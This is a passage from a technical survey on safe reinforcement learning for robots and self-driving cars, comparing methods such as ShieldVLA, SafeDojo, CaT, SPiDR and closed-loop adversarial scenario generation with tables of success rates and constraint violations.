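Within the safe region, the robot gets no reward for keeping its distance from danger. If the shortest route runs near the edge of the safe set, the task reward may push the policy right up to that edge, where a small error by the critic matters most. The threshold δ provides a buffer. On a simulated car, raising δ from 0 to 0.05 cut the average cost from 4.24 to 0.82, and the success rate rose slightly from 0.42 to 0.46. At 0.15, the cost was 0.08 and the success rate was 0.41.

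For the car, the wheeled robot and the arm, the critic estimates whether the current policy would stay safe, although the safe set is defined by whether any policy could. This is because the estimate uses the next action that the current policy would choose. A car 11 m from an obstacle would count as unsafe if its policy had not yet learned to brake. In the household tasks, the critic evaluates all 20 possible actions and bases its estimate on the best one.

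### Results in five simulated environments

Tayal and Nambi tested ShieldVLA on a car viewed from above, a wheeled robot driving to a coloured ball, a household robot that either navigated or fetched objects, and an arm reaching past an upright cylinder. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on task reward, with SafeVLA, which uses a Lagrange multiplier, and with VisionCBF, which comes from earlier work on learning safe control from images. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the average cost. The success rate again excludes episodes with a violation.

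| Environment | Reward only | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA | Cost reduction from SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.08 / 45.7 | 0.22 / 2.66 | 0.18 / 1.31 | 0.32 / 1.30 | 51% |
| Wheeled robot | 0.30 / 22.2 | 0.34 / 14.6 | 0.38 / 12.1 | 0.54 / 6.90 | 53% |
| Household navigation | 0.45 / 13.2 | 0.59 / 1.82 | 0.24 / 1.22 | 0.68 / 1.44 | 21% |
| Household fetching | 0.15 / 14.1 | 0.34 / 8.98 | 0.18 / 6.34 | 0.49 / 5.50 | 39% |
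| Arm | 0.10 / 45.0 | 0.34 / 13.4 | 0.29 / 6.8 | 0.45 / 3.50 | 74% |

ShieldVLA had the highest success rate in all five environments and the lowest cost in four. In the fifth, household navigation, VisionCBF had a lower cost but succeeded in only 24% of episodes, compared with 68% for ShieldVLA.

The paper's abstract gives an average cost reduction of 57% from SafeVLA, but the five reductions in these results average about 47%, and the total cost across the environments falls by 55%. The abstract's average gain in success rate, 0.13, does match the results. The car results are also inconsistent. The trend in the threshold test suggests a cost below 0.08 at the default threshold of 0.2, but the main result is 1.30.

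Even with the improvement, the wheeled robot failed or broke a rule in nearly half its episodes. Its average cost was 6.90, more than twice its training budget of 3, although test episodes could last four times as long as training episodes. The arm's cost was 3.50, above its budget of 2, and its episodes were the same length in training and testing.

Tayal and Nambi tested how much the training rule contributes by keeping the wheeled robot's critic but using its estimates as an adaptively weighted penalty alongside the task reward.

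| Method on the wheeled robot | Success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 0.34 | 14.6 |
| ShieldVLA's critic used as a penalty | 0.33 | 7.80 |
| ShieldVLA's full rule | 0.54 | 6.90 |

The penalty version had about the same success rate as SafeVLA but roughly half the cost. This suggests most of the reduction in cost came from the critic, while the gain in success came from not changing the task reward in safe states. Tayal and Nambi ran this test in only one environment, and SafeVLA differs from the penalty version in other ways too.

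### Predicting collisions with a learned video model

*SafeDojo* (2026) anticipates harm in another way, by training a vision-language-action model (the policy) on imagined attempts. The policy proposes eight motor commands, and a large video model predicts the next eight frames from those commands and the current image. The policy then uses the predicted image to choose the next eight commands, and so on until the attempt ends. One network scores each frame for task success. A much smaller network, the *safety head*, estimates the probability that each proposed command will cause contact with an obstacle.

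The safety head predicts whether the proposed commands will cause contact, not whether the robot could still avoid it later, so this is not reachability. Training also again uses a limit on average cost and a Lagrange multiplier. For each starting image and instruction, the policy makes 16 imagined attempts, and the update favours those with higher reward and lower cost than the others.

The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the limit on the average cost is 0.2. Suppose an attempt lasts 240 steps, with a contact probability of 0.9 at four of them and 0 at the rest. The average over all the steps would be 0.015, far below the limit, but the average of the top 16 is 0.225, which is above it.

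The researchers tested the method on 16 simulated tasks with an obstacle near the target object, and on another set of tasks with the obstacle further along the robot's path. The policies trained only with obstacles near the target. The researchers also ran ten trials of each of five tasks on physical robot arms, with a box in the way. Each cell below gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot completed the task, then the percentage in which it did so without touching the obstacle.

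| Method | Obstacle near target | Obstacle along path | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 52.1 / 39.0 | 52.1 / 43.4 | 20 / 10 |
| AEGIS (runtime filter) | 32.4 / 28.5 | 33.1 / 30.5 | 18 / 16 |
| SafeVLA | 54.3 / 45.0 | 56.5 / 49.5 | 40 / 36 |
| WMPO (video model, no safety cost) | 60.6 / 44.9 | 55.8 / 46.1 | 52 / 18 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5 / 53.3 | 57.0 / 49.6 | 76 / 70 |

SafeDojo completed tasks safely 8.25 percentage points more often than SafeVLA when the obstacle was near the target, but only 0.12 points more often when it was along the path. The published percentages suggest 50 episodes per task, which would make the smaller difference one episode in 800. When the obstacle was near the target, about one in six of the tasks SafeDojo completed still involved contact, making them unsafe successes.

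In physical trials, 70% of SafeDojo's attempts were both successful and free of contact, compared with 18% for WMPO, which also trains in a video model but has no safety cost. With 50 trials per method, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large.

In tests on a single simulated task, removing the safety head reduced safe completions from 48% to 38%. Giving the head the predicted future as well as the current scene and commands raised safe completions only from 48% to 50%, so the prediction added little to the safety estimate. The starting value of the multiplier mattered much more. Safe completions were 38% with a value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training has only 20 to 100 policy updates, which leaves little time to correct a poor starting value.

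### Learning where danger begins

All these methods need examples close to the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s in two recordings. In one it brakes 30 m from an obstacle and stops in time, and in the other it brakes 5 m away and crashes. The boundary could be anywhere between 5 m and 30 m. Adding a stop from 11 m and a crash from 9 m narrows it to between 9 m and 11 m. The car has to brake in these examples, because a crash without braking does not show whether braking would have prevented it.

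Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that their critic can learn the boundary only in states the policy visits, and that if violations are very rare, the engineer effectively has to tune the threshold δ by hand.

Successful training can make this problem worse, because a safer policy produces fewer near-misses for the critic to learn from. ShieldVLA's critic also learns from stored experience, but for the wheeled robot the store holds only 500,000 steps of a 12-million-step training run. If new steps replace the oldest ones, as is usual, each crash disappears from the store 500,000 steps after it happens, or about 4% of the run. The critic could then gradually forget which situations are dangerous.

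Researchers can create the missing examples deliberately. Chen and colleagues disturbed their simulated humanoid at the start of each episode to push it towards a violation. *SafeDojo* used 1,500 simulated recordings for each group of four tasks, 750 of them with collisions. One SafeVLA policy experienced 4,282 unsafe episodes during training, nearly six times as many as each of those sets contained.

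The safety head in *SafeDojo* learned from yes/no contact labels, which do not distinguish a near-miss from a wide clearance. To adapt the method to the physical robots, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe ones. This avoided damage but meant that all the examples of contact came from the simulator.

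## Training for physical robots

Many of a physical robot's limits come from its hardware. Too much torque can damage a motor, and a fall can break the robot and whatever it lands on. Engineers usually discourage such events with penalty terms in the reward. Several groups have instead trained policies under explicit limits, mostly in simulation, and then run them on physical robots.

### Why robots do most of their exploring in simulation

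Solo-12 is a light four-legged robot whose motors should not apply more than 3 N·m of torque. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a policy that sends each of the robot's 12 joints a target angle 50 times a second. The motor controller applies 4 N·m for every radian between the target and the actual angle, so an error of 0.75 rad reaches the limit.

If the untrained policy's outputs are random with a standard deviation of 1, each unit shifts the target by 0.5 rad, and the joints start at their default angles, then each joint has a 13% chance of exceeding 3 N·m at any step. The chance that at least one of the 12 joints exceeds it is 82%, so an overload would occur in about 40 steps every second. The commands would also keep reversing direction, which wears out gears even at low torque.

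Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, point out that policies trained only for reward often switch rapidly between extreme commands. A simulated humanoid learned to stand equally well under each of three objectives, but its average control effort was 37.2 with no penalty, 27.5 with the benchmark's standard penalty, and 5.6 when the algorithm minimised effort while keeping the reward above a set level.

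The amount of practice needed is another obstacle to training on a real robot. Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12 to walk on flat ground in an hour by simulating 4,096 robots at once. One real robot would have needed about 45 days of continuous walking to collect the same data, not counting repairs.

Bohez and colleagues trained one policy on real hardware, a Sawyer arm holding a small cube. The arm had to reach target positions while keeping the cube visible to a camera at least 95% of the time, with obstacles blocking part of the view. They capped the gripper's speed at 7 cm/s in each direction. At 20 commands a second, a random command could move it at most 3.5 mm along each axis before the next one. The policy met the visibility requirement after about 200 training steps, and by about step 2,500 it reached targets as well as that requirement allowed. Since the obstacles never moved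 and the policy received no camera image, it learned the task only for that arrangement of obstacles.

A cautious starting policy also reduces the risk, because the robot explores around behaviour that already works. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that trained a collection of policies in simulation, then chose among them through cautious trials on the real robot. A recovery policy, like the one Daneshmand and colleagues used to prevent falls, takes over when exploration goes wrong. Resets end an attempt before the damage gets worse, but somebody has to put the robot and the cup back each time, and a reset triggered by a collision comes too late to prevent that collision.

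A cost limit in the training objective does not replace these measures. In *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) consider constraint violations during training inevitable because the policy has to explore.

### Replacing reward terms with limits

Researchers have often adopted constraints to save work as much as to improve safety. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) say in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that tuning the reward for a walking robot often takes several months. They used only three reward terms, for following the commanded velocity, keeping torque low and keeping commands smooth, and turned everything else into 11 constraints. Six of these limit how often something happens, such as a joint exceeding its permitted angle, speed or torque, or any part other than the feet touching the ground. The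 other five mostly limit average values, such as how fast the feet slide.

They trained seven simulated robots weighing 11 to 135 kg, including the humanoid Atlas. They retuned only one reward weight for each robot, the one for torque. They also adjusted some limits to suit each robot's size and shape, but the software could read the joint speed and torque limits from the robot's description file.

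For comparison, the researchers took a conventional 12-term reward, carefully tuned for the four-legged robot Raibo, and used it unchanged on ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs. The resulting policy walked badly in simulation. With constraints, ANYmal C followed commands about as well as Raibo did. An engineer could presumably have retuned the 12-term reward, so the comparison measures how much work it takes to change robots, not which method gives the better final result.

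Kim and colleagues then ran the policies on the real Raibo and on a smaller robot, Mini-cheetah, over slippery hills, stairs and loose planks. They recorded about 25 minutes of Raibo's sensor data outdoors.

| Joint limit | Permitted share of readings | In simulation | On the real Raibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Speed | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Torque | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

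The real robot stayed well within all three limits overall, but it still exceeded them at times. At 100 control steps a second, its 12 joints produced 1.8 million readings in 25 minutes. About 3,600 of these, or 0.2%, were above the torque limit. Whether that matters depends on how far above the limit they were, which a yes/no cost does not record.

Bohez and colleagues minimised a cost while requiring a certain level of task performance, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Their simulated four-legged robot, Minitaur, had to walk at a minimum speed using as little power as possible. They compared this with fixed penalty weights on power, combined with a reward that stopped growing at the target speed. Each cell below gives the difference from the target speed in m/s, then the power cost in watts, which includes a penalty for legs hitting the body.

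| Target speed | Weight 0.003 | Weight 0.001 | Weight 0.0003 | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | −0.10 / 36 | −0.01 / 104 | +0.07 / 112 | +0.01 / 127 |
| 0.3 m/s | −0.30 / 50 | +0.06 / 155 | +0.16 / 213 | +0.04 / 90 |
| 0.5 m/s | −0.50 / 61 | +0.13 / 251 | +0.13 / 333 | +0.05 / 143 |

With the largest weight, the robot stood still at every target speed. A weight of 0.001 worked well at 0.1 m/s, where the robot used less power than it did with the constraint. At 0.5 m/s, however, the same weight made the robot overshoot the target speed and use 75% more power than it did with the constraint.

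### A robot trained with no reward at all

In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) set the reward to zero and expressed the task entirely as constraints. Their robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from a random pose. At the end of the episode, each hip had to be within 0.001 rad of its target angle and each knee within 1 mm of its target position. The robot also had to avoid falling, touching the floor with its body, swinging a leg faster than 2 rad/s, and finishing at a tilt. A Lagrange multiplier for each constraint replaced hand-chosen weights.

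Ishihara and colleagues tried five hand-designed rewards, and none got the simulated robot fully upright, though they do not rule out that another reward could. The robot did get fully upright when they used only constraints on its final pose and on falling. They then added the other constraints one at a time and averaged the results of ten simulated runs for each combination.

| Constraints | Time with body on floor | Peak leg speed | Final sideways tilt |
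|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and falling | 0.5% | 3.0 rad/s | 3.9° |
| Adding body contact | 0.1% | 8.9 rad/s | 6.9° |
| Adding leg speed | 1.0% | 1.1 rad/s | 3.8° |
| Adding tilt | 0.6% | 1.7 rad/s | 0.06° |

When the designers prohibited body contact, the robot's body touched the floor less, but its legs swung nearly three times as fast, which would have put a person standing beside it in more danger. Limiting leg speed solved that problem, but body contact then rose to twice its original level. The designers had to think of each hazard separately, because reducing one could increase another.

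Ishihara and colleagues tested the policy trained with all five kinds of constraint on the real robot, which stood up from all 19 starting poses, including nine chosen to be especially difficult. This is good evidence that the task transferred to hardware, but weaker evidence about the safety limits, since the researchers measured contact and leg speed in simulation. The approach suits tasks with a clear end point. The researchers acknowledge that a goal such as walking as fast as possible is hard to express without a reward.

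### Comparing constrained algorithms

Lee and colleagues compared several algorithms on a simulated ANYmal C robot walking on flat ground, with joint speeds limited to 6 rad/s. Their preferred method applies a penalty only while the cost is over its limit. It also rescales the reward and cost signals to a similar size before combining them, so the same penalty weight can suit different tasks.

| Method | Reward | Violations per episode |
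|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 24.96 | 533 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 23.68 | 0.99 |
| Logarithmic barrier, rescaled | 24.67 | 1.33 |
| Penalty above the limit | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| Penalty above the limit, rescaled | 24.13 | 0.49 |

The best methods almost eliminated violations and reduced the reward by only about 3%. Their ranking is uncertain because the differences between methods are smaller than the variation in their results. They differed more clearly in how easy they were to tune. The rescaled penalty worked with the first weight Lee and colleagues tried, 1, whereas the ordinary penalty had 62 violations per episode at that weight and needed a weight of 120. The Lagrange multiplier was harder to set up because, with a limit of zero violations, it could only rise. Two of its five settings produced policies with almost no violations but a reward below 2, so the robot hardly did the task.

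They also tested different costs for the same limit. A yes/no flag led to 0.53 violations per episode, while a cost that grew with the square of the excess led to 2.77. But the violations were smaller with the squared cost, with an average deviation of 0.64 compared with 1.02 for the flag. An engineer worried about a gear that breaks at a certain speed might prefer the squared cost, since rare large violations would do more damage than frequent small ones.

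For the hardware test, Lee and colleagues used a four-legged robot with wheels for feet. They limited its leg joints to 6 rad/s and 75 N·m, although the motors could reach about 8 rad/s and 100 N·m. This time the comparison policy had ordinary penalty terms for the same limits. Both policies drove over a block 20 cm high. The constrained policy slowed down before the drop, briefly exceeded the joint speed limit twice, and kept torque within its limit throughout. The policy with penalty terms sped up before the drop and broke the limits much more often.

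When the robot then stepped sideways at full speed under each policy, the constrained policy produced longer, slower strides with fewer violations and followed the command about equally well. The comparison covered only two scenarios, and neither policy stayed within the limits all the time. It is still more useful than the simulated comparison because the alternative policy was a serious attempt to respect the limits.

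### Cutting off future reward after a violation

Engineers often end a simulated episode when the robot falls. *CaT*, short for "constraints as terminations", extends this to all constraints, but a violation only gives the episode a probability of ending. For each constraint i, the algorithm divides the current excess by the largest excess seen recently. The probability of ending at that step is

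δ = max over i of [ pᵢ × min(1, excessᵢ / largest recent excessᵢ) ],

where pᵢ is the highest probability that constraint i can cause. The simulation does not actually stop. The algorithm multiplies the reward at that step and all later rewards by 1 − δ, which has the same effect on average.

Suppose Solo-12 applies 3.3 N·m, which is 0.3 above its limit. If the largest recent excess is 1.2 and p is 0.25, then δ is 0.25 × 0.3/1.2 = 0.0625, and the robot loses about 6% of its future reward. If it keeps this up for 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, it loses about 72%. As training lowers the largest recent excess, the same 0.3 N·m reduces future reward more, and δ reaches 0.25 when the largest recent excess is 0.3.

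The rewards must never be negative, or the policy could learn to break limits to avoid them, like the robots that learned to crash because each step carried a penalty.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for knee and body collisions and for foot forces above 50 N. For the other constraints, including torque, p started at 0.05, so that the robot could explore at first, and rose to 0.25 during training. They compared this setup with stricter versions on flat ground in simulation.

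| Method | Reward | Time above torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends the episode | 0 | – |
| p = 1 for every constraint | 0 | – |
| Rescaled penalty from Lee and colleagues | 593 | 8% |
| *CaT* | 683 | 0.5% |

Both strict versions learned nothing. With more than 60 constraint terms, an untrained robot is always breaking at least one, as the torque calculation above suggests, so if every violation removes all future reward, the policy gets no reward to learn from.

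They then tested the real Solo-12 on stairs, a slope and a 24 cm platform about as high as its body. One version of *CaT* rewarded following the commanded velocity, and another made that a constraint too. A third version enforced rules for a natural walking style everywhere instead of only on flat ground. Each cell gives the success rate, then the share of time torque was above 3 N·m, from 40 attempts per obstacle.

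| Obstacle | Velocity as reward | Velocity as constraint | Style rules everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% / 0.08% | 97.5% / 0.5% | 50% / 2.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% / 0.3% | 85% / 1.8% | 40% / 4.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% / 0.3% | 95% / 1.2% | 30% / 2.0% |
| Platform | 77.5% / 1.1% | 85% / 3.4% | 17.5% / 5.4% |

Making velocity a constraint doubled the success rate on the sideways stairs but raised torque violations on every obstacle. With velocity as a reward, the robot often did not walk over the sideways stairs, which kept the torque low. The style rules did harm because some conflicted with the task. For example, a robot cannot keep its body level while climbing a platform.

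External cameras tracked the robot and gave it an accurate map of the obstacles, so these results do not include errors from its own sensors. The hardware test also did not include a comparison with a policy trained with ordinary penalties.

It is hard to say which algorithm an engineer should choose. *CaT* did better than the rescaled penalty in tests by Chane-Sane and colleagues, but it failed to learn the Tachyon 3 task in tests by Ishihara and colleagues. That task's main constraints apply at the last step, when hardly any future reward is left to remove, which may explain the failure. In each of these comparisons, the researchers got the best results from the method they had developed or modified themselves.

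### How the machine breaks a limit that the simulator met

A policy can stay within its limits in every simulated episode and still exceed them on the robot because the simulator gets some of the physics wrong.

Gearbox friction increases the torque a motor needs for a given movement. If the simulator leaves out some of this friction, real torques will be higher than simulated ones. Too little friction under the robot's feet causes slips, and the sudden correction can also exceed a torque limit.

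*Delay* makes the policy act on old information. Bohez and colleagues simulated the 20 ms lag they had measured between Minitaur's sensors and its motors. A joint turning at 6 rad/s moves 0.12 rad in that time. Solo-12's motor controller would respond to an error of that size by changing the torque by about 0.5 N·m, or a sixth of the limit.

*Heat* builds up over minutes, so a motor can stay under its torque limit at every step and still overheat. The electrical resistance of copper also rises by about 0.4% per degree, so windings 50 °C hotter have about 20% more resistance and produce more heat for the same current. Training episodes last 10 seconds for Solo-12 and 30 seconds for Minitaur, too short for overheating to show up even if the simulator models temperature.

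Contact forces are hard to simulate because impacts are brief. A simulator that advances in 5 ms steps can at best report the average force over each step. A foot strike that averages 50 N over one step is just within Solo-12's limit in simulation. If the real impact delivers the same impulse in 1 ms, the force averages 250 N during that time.

The gear-assembly experiment by Ding and colleagues shows how far contact forces on a real robot can depart from the limit set in simulation. A robot arm had to push a gear onto a shaft and turn it until the teeth engaged. In simulation, the researchers allowed contact forces above 15 N in at most 0.2% of samples. These are the average peak forces in successful trials on the real arm.

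| Training method | Peak force |
|---|---|
| No force constraint | 53.4 N |
| Squared penalty with a multiplier | 28.7 N |
| Same, also responding to changes in cost | 21.5 N |

The constraint more than halved the peak force in the best case, but the average peak was still well above 15 N. The limit allowed rare peaks, so this does not prove that the arm exceeded its permitted rate. The averages exclude failed trials, which might have involved larger forces. The constraint also helped the arm succeed in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 30% without it. Ding and colleagues describe their constraints as soft and say that performance on the real robot depends heavily on an accurate simulator.

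### Training to a tighter limit

The simplest response is to train under a stricter limit than the real one. Suppose a leg motor must not exceed 60 N·m, and the real torque may be up to 20% higher than the simulated torque for the same movement. The training limit should then be 60/1.2 = 50 N·m, because a simulated torque of 50 N·m corresponds to at most 60 N·m on the robot.

The training limit depends on what "20% error" means. If the simulated torque is 20% below the real one, a simulated torque of 50 N·m corresponds to a real torque of 50/0.8 = 62.5 N·m, and the training limit should be 48 N·m.

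Most constrained methods allow occasional violations, and training with a tighter limit does not eliminate them. Suppose every torque on the real robot is 20% higher than in simulation. If a policy trained with a limit of 60 N·m exceeds it in 1% of simulated steps and spends another 9% between 50 and 60 N·m, the real robot will exceed 60 N·m in 10% of steps. If a policy trained with a limit of 50 N·m exceeds that limit in 1% of simulated steps, the real robot will exceed 60 N·m in 1% of steps, which is the rate the engineer accepted in simulation.

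The margin also covers only errors that grow with torque. If the robot trips while using 50 N·m and the impact adds 15, the total is 65 N·m, which the margin does not cover. Because of the margin, the policy will have learned not to climb a stair that needs 55 N·m, even though the motor can supply that torque.

Lee and colleagues set strict training limits to make their test demanding, but this also meant that real speeds and torques could exceed those limits by about a third before reaching the motors' physical limits. A short peak above 6 rad/s therefore broke the training limit but did not necessarily overload the motor. The torque margin in Ding and colleagues' simulated walking task was smaller and would absorb an error of less than 7%.

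### Training over a range of physics

*Domain randomisation* varies the simulator's physics during training so that the policy does not depend on one setting. Kim and colleagues varied motor friction, ground friction, control delay, sensor noise, the motor controller's settings and the shape of the feet. Bohez and colleagues also varied Minitaur's mass, battery voltage and sensor calibration, and pushed its body with random forces.

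Training across many simulated settings helps a policy cope with a robot that differs from any one simulation, but it does not guarantee that the policy will stay within a cost limit on every robot. As and colleagues point out that the usual method averages the cost over all the simulated settings. Suppose a robot trains on five kinds of floor with a limit of 0.1 falls per episode, and its expected falls per episode on the five floors are 0, 0, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.4. The average is 0.1, so the policy meets the limit. If the robot then works in a building with the slipperiest floor, it will fall, on average, four times as often as the limit allows.

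A stricter approach requires the policy to meet the limit under the worst physics in the range. Some methods do this by training an adversary, a second policy that learns to make conditions as difficult as possible for the first. According to As and colleagues, this problem is hard to solve, partly because the worst conditions for reward and for cost can differ. For example, a sticky floor may slow the robot most, while a slippery one may cause the most falls. Such methods also often require substantial changes to the training software.

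*SPiDR* instead keeps ordinary domain randomisation and changes the cost. As and colleagues first prove that

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL/(1 − γ)] × average mismatch.

The *mismatch* is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, and L measures how quickly the expected future cost changes with the state. With γ = 0.99, the fraction γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even a small error at each step can add a lot to the real cost.

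Nobody can measure the mismatch without running the real robot. The method estimates it by giving the same state and action to several simulators with different physics and seeing how much their predictions vary. The training cost becomes

c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a),

where v is the variance of the predicted next states, summed over all the quantities that describe the state, and λ is here a fixed weight instead of a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose four simulators predict that a walking robot will tilt by 3.9°, 4.0°, 4.0° and 4.1° after a slow step. The variance is 0.005, and the extra cost is negligible. For a fast step they predict 1°, 3°, 5° and 7°, with a variance of 5. If λ is 0.01, the fast step has an extra cost of 0.05 even if the robot stays upright in all four simulations. The policy therefore learns to avoid movements whose outcome depends on physics that the engineer doesn't know exactly.

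As and colleagues tested ordinary domain randomisation and *SPiDR* on a fast remote-controlled car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, with no training on either machine. Ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limits in simulation but greatly exceeded them on both real robots, while *SPiDR* met them on both. The car also did its task better with *SPiDR*, because the ordinary policy often drove past the target and the more cautious *SPiDR* policy did not. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward when moving from simulation to hardware.

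*SPiDR* completed every Go1 trial without a fall, while RAMU, an existing robust method, followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The comparison may be unfair because RAMU ran with its default settings. *SPiDR* required little extra computation. In three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to meet the safety limit, and training took only slightly longer.

The guarantee covers only expected cost, and it depends on λ being large enough, which the engineer cannot verify without real data. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, such as motor heating, their predictions can agree and all be wrong. In one simulated car test, the training simulator left out effects present in the test, and *SPiDR* was the only method that met the limit. Its extra caution can therefore compensate for some missing physics, but only where the simulators' predictions already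 vary enough to trigger that caution.

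## Choosing and generating dangerous scenarios for training

A car learns nothing from a collision penalty about hazards that never occur in training, just as a robot learns nothing from the plate penalty in a kitchen with clear counters. Varying the simulator's physics does not add these hazards. Most research on this problem concerns self-driving cars, for which there are many recordings of ordinary traffic but very few of crashes.

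### Why ordinary driving teaches little about crashes

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains the problem in terms of noise. At each update, the algorithm uses a batch of episodes to estimate which change to the network would improve the policy. If a hazard occurs in one episode in 10,000, almost every episode in the batch contains no information about it, but each one still adds random variation to the estimate.

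Including ordinary episodes in the estimate provably multiplies its variance by at least 1/p under simplifying assumptions, where p is the fraction of episodes that contain the hazard. If p is 1/10,000, the variance is at least 10,000 times as large, and offsetting the increase would take a batch at least 10,000 times larger.

The proof assumes that ordinary episodes do not, on average, push the network in any direction. This is roughly true of a policy that already drives well and only has to learn to handle the hazard. A beginner still learns a lot from ordinary episodes, such as how to stay in its lane, so it still needs them in training.

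As with safety critics, the problem gets worse as the policy improves. If the crash rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, a million episodes contain 100 crashes instead of 10,000.

Giving rare cases more weight helps only up to a point. Liu and Feng report that in image recognition for cars, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. They also suggest using models that reason well enough to learn from few examples, since people learn to drive in under 100 hours.

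### From a list of hazards to a training set

An engineer who wants a policy to practise on dangerous situations has five jobs:

1. List the hazards.
2. Find or generate cases of each.
3. Discard cases that are impossible to survive or too unrealistic to matter.
4. Choose what share of training the remaining cases should make up.
5. Check that ordinary driving has not got worse.

The choice of hazards for training limits what the policy can learn. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) uses three: a vehicle crossing the car's path, a head-on threat that the car must swerve around, and one that it must brake for. It leaves out rear-end collisions to focus on situations that require the car to act. A policy trained only on these scenes gets no practice with other hazards, such as a child chasing a ball.

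Many candidate scenarios fail the checks. Theocharous and colleagues tried to create 1,060 dangerous encounters from 53 recorded scenes. In 979 of them, the other vehicle had a physically possible path to the collision point. The researchers selected 259 of these for variety, then rejected 71 of the selected encounters because of faults in the geometry or the images, leaving 188.

### Where the dangerous cases come from

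Some dangerous scenarios already occur in real driving. Tesla has described a *shadow mode*, which looks for rare events by comparing what the human driver did with what the driving software would have done. Liu and Feng found no published details of how it works.

Altering recorded traffic provides many more cases. Theocharous and colleagues first turn a recording into a three-dimensional scene in which they can move individual vehicles. They pick a point that the recorded car will reach in 5 to 15 seconds and plan a path that brings another vehicle there at the same moment. They also calculate a swerve or a stop that avoids the collision, which gives the policy a correct response to copy. Each accepted scene takes about 20 minutes of computing, most of it for the reconstruction.

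The designer can also train the other vehicle by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for endangering the car. This can reveal manoeuvres that nobody thought to list, but a vehicle rewarded only for collisions may simply ram the car.

Real crashes show what dangerous drivers do. For *RCG* (Real-world Crash Grounding), Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents. They removed videos with poor images, too little footage before the crash or an unavoidable collision, and extracted approximate paths from the remaining 144. They then labelled the behaviour of 385 road users by hand as safe, neutral or unsafe.

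A network learned from these labels and a much larger set of ordinary driving data to recognise which behaviours resemble one another. To create a new scene, the method considers 32 possible paths for the opponent, keeps the six that come closest to the car, then chooses from those the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour.

Generative models can produce scenes from a written description. In *AnchorDrive* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user might ask for a vehicle that changes lanes in front of the car and causes a rear-end collision. A large language model controls both vehicles to create this scene, but its movements tend to be unnatural. The system keeps only a few key positions from them and uses a *diffusion model*, a network that turns random noise into realistic examples, to draw new paths through those positions. Jiang and colleagues built the system for testing, but its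 scenes could also be used in training.

### Closed-loop adversarial training

A policy can memorise a fixed set of dangerous scenes, so *closed-loop adversarial training* (CAT) keeps generating new ones that target the current policy's weaknesses as training proceeds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in a paper of the same name. CAT is unrelated to *CaT*, the method that cuts off a walking robot's future reward after a violation.

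The scenes come from a public collection of traffic recordings by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Each lasts nine seconds. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a recorded scene at random. Keep the first second as it was, and choose one other vehicle as the opponent.
2. Predict what the opponent might do. A network trained on real traffic proposes 32 paths for the next eight seconds and gives each a probability.
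3. Look up the paths that the car took in its last five attempts at this scene, and how likely the policy was to take each one.
4. Score each of the opponent's paths (formula below).
5. Run the scene with the highest-scoring path. The policy drives, learns from the result, and adds its new path to the stored ones.

The score of the opponent's path i is

Pᵢ × Σⱼ ( Pⱼ × 0.99ᵏ ),

where Pᵢ is the probability of that path, Pⱼ is the probability of the car's stored path j, and k is the time step at which the two first collide. If they never collide, the term for j is zero. The factor 0.99ᵏ gives less weight to later collisions, because predictions become less certain.

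Suppose the five stored paths are equally likely, and consider three of the opponent's options.

| Opponent's path | Probability | Collisions with stored paths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.70 | None | 0 |
| Cuts in | 0.20 | Three of five, at step 20 | 0.20 × 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.098 |
| Swerves across the road | 0.02 | All five, at step 10 | 0.02 × 1 × 0.90 = 0.018 |

CAT chooses the cut-in. The swerve would hit the car more reliably, but real drivers rarely do it. If the policy learns to slow down for cut-ins, its newer paths will stop colliding with the cut-in path, and a different attack will eventually get the highest score.

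Generating a scene took about 3.3 seconds, compared with two and a half minutes for STRIVE, an earlier method that caused crashes about as often. This speed makes it practical to generate scenes during training.

Zhang, Li and colleagues trained policies on 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others. They compared CAT with training on recorded traffic alone, on attacks that followed hand-written rules, and on attacks generated against the recorded car's path before training began. Each cell gives the share of the route completed, then the crash rate.

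| Training | Recorded traffic | Dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 72.9% / 19.9% | 63.5% / 43.3% |
| Rule-based attacks | 62.4% / 15.6% | 56.7% / 30.3% |
| Attacks generated beforehand | 68.9% / 17.2% | 63.5% / 37.0% |
| CAT | 72.5% / 13.4% | 67.6% / 28.2% |

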